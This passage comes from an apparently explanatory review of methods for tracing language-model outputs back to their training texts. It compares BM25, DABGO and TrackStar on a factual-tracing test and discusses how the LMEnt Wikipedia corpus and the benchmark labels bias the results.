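*F* estimates the average squared gradient of each parameter, so to a first approximation DABGO computes a corrected gradient dot product without calculating a gradient for each training text. But it needs two passes through the whole training set for every query. Because it uses the absolute value, it also gives high scores to texts that make the output less likely.

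For the factual test, Berdoz and colleagues prompted the model with subjects such as "Ancient Rome." and traced the 25 sentences it wrote. They took one training step on a method's top *k* texts together and measured how far the sentence's probability moved, as a percentage of its original value:

$$\tau_k=\frac{\left|p_{\theta_k}(q)-p_\theta(q)\right|}{p_\theta(q)}$$

| Method | *k* = 1 | *k* = 3 | *k* = 5 | *k* = 10 | *k* = 20 |
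|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random texts | 1.6 | 4.3 | 4.7 | 8.8 | 8.9 |
| BM25 | 159.1 | 90.8 | 67.3 | 57.0 | 68.3 |
| Gecko embeddings | 43.5 | 55.6 | 55.2 | 29.9 | 14.5 |
| TrackStar | 3.9 | 6.3 | 7.4 | 8.9 | 10.3 |
| DABGO | 133.8 | 101.2 | 75.9 | 77.7 | 76.7 |

BM25 does best when only the top text counts, and DABGO does best when three or more count. With 25 sentences and no error margins, the differences between these two could easily be due to chance. TrackStar is barely better than random, although it was well ahead of BM25 on influence in the C4 search.

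The scoring may explain BM25's improvement. In the C4 test, the score covered only a short answer, such as "Paris". Here it covers a whole sentence, which BM25 also uses as its query, so BM25 finds texts with the same phrases. Training on those texts makes the model more likely to produce those phrases.

TrackStar's steep drop in performance is harder to explain. Its top result for the sentence about ancient Rome was a list of rulers in the British Isles. Berdoz and colleagues ran TrackStar without its correction for wording that queries share, but it still found influential sentences without that correction in Chang and colleagues' test. The small model may be part of the reason, since TrackStar finds supporting text better in larger models.

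The test measures only influence and has no labels for supporting passages. Because the score uses an absolute value, a text can score well by making the sentence less likely. A fall can never exceed 100%, however, so BM25's 159.1 must include some large rises. Some of the sentences are also false. For example, the model wrote that Mount Everest is 8,948 metres high, which is about 100 metres too high. A text that gives the correct height would contradict that sentence but might still have influenced it.

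### What a clean corpus leaves out

Models trained only on Wikipedia answer fewer factual questions correctly. The best LMEnt model correctly answered 7.4% of the questions in PopQA, a test of mostly obscure facts, while OLMo-2-1B answered 13.9%. On questions whose subject and answer often occur together, the scores were proportionally closer, at 66% and 74%. A tracing test can only use facts that the model gets right, so one built on LMEnt would mostly cover common facts, which are easier to trace because they have many supporting chunks.

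The text is also unusually clean. Gottesman and colleagues chose Wikipedia partly because a single snapshot contains few contradictions. It also lacks most of the spam, repeated notices and rambling pages that caused errors for TrackStar on C4. Training on Wikipedia six times repeats the same sentences, whereas web training data may state a fact in hundreds of different wordings, some of them wrong.

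The relative frequency of facts carries over best from one corpus to another. Kandpal and colleagues compared document counts for trivia questions across corpora and found a rank correlation of 0.90 between Wikipedia and C4 and 0.87 between Wikipedia and the Pile.

Another option is to annotate a web corpus in the same way. LMEnt's annotations took five days on eight H100 GPUs, or 960 GPU-hours. At that rate, C4 would take about 43,000 GPU-hours, several times as many as computing the gradients for an 8-billion-parameter model. Web pages also lack the links between entities that Wikipedia's editors provide, though Gottesman and colleagues found that an entity linker alone works fairly well.

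### Which methods the mismatches favour

Labels that depend on names probably favour BM25. Chang and colleagues acknowledge a slight bias of this kind but don't report scores without the labels they added by matching names, so the size of the effect is unknown. Chen and colleagues ran a test with reworded queries, but it measured the effect of the query's wording, not of the labels.

Unlabelled sources could also hurt gradient-based methods, if those methods find supporting texts whose wording the labels miss. This doesn't seem to be the main reason for BM25's lead, because its lead over TrackStar in MRR grew on C4, where a judge could accept any wording. The change to longer texts may have hidden some benefit to TrackStar from the better labels.

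When benchmark sentences are absent from the training text, a tracing method's score could be too high or too low. The model has had less chance to learn a sentence it never read, so that sentence's gradient may be larger and easier to detect than a real source's. But a method that is good at finding what the model did read gets no credit when those texts are missing from the candidate pool.

No published study appears to have measured this. Researchers could measure it by using exact text search to split the labelled sentences in Chang and colleagues' existing rankings into those that occur in C4 and those that don't. If TrackStar ranked the two groups differently and BM25 did not, the difference would probably come from training. BM25 is a useful control because sentences that other websites copy tend to be about better-known subjects, and such sentences may be easier to find with any method.

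Testing on isolated sentences probably helps gradient and embedding methods, because it removes the unrelated text around a fact. Yu and colleagues showed that such text can obscure the relevant tokens, but their experiments used only a few thousand documents and fine-tuned models. LMEnt would allow a cleaner test: each method could rank the chunks that a model trained on, then the same text split into single sentences.
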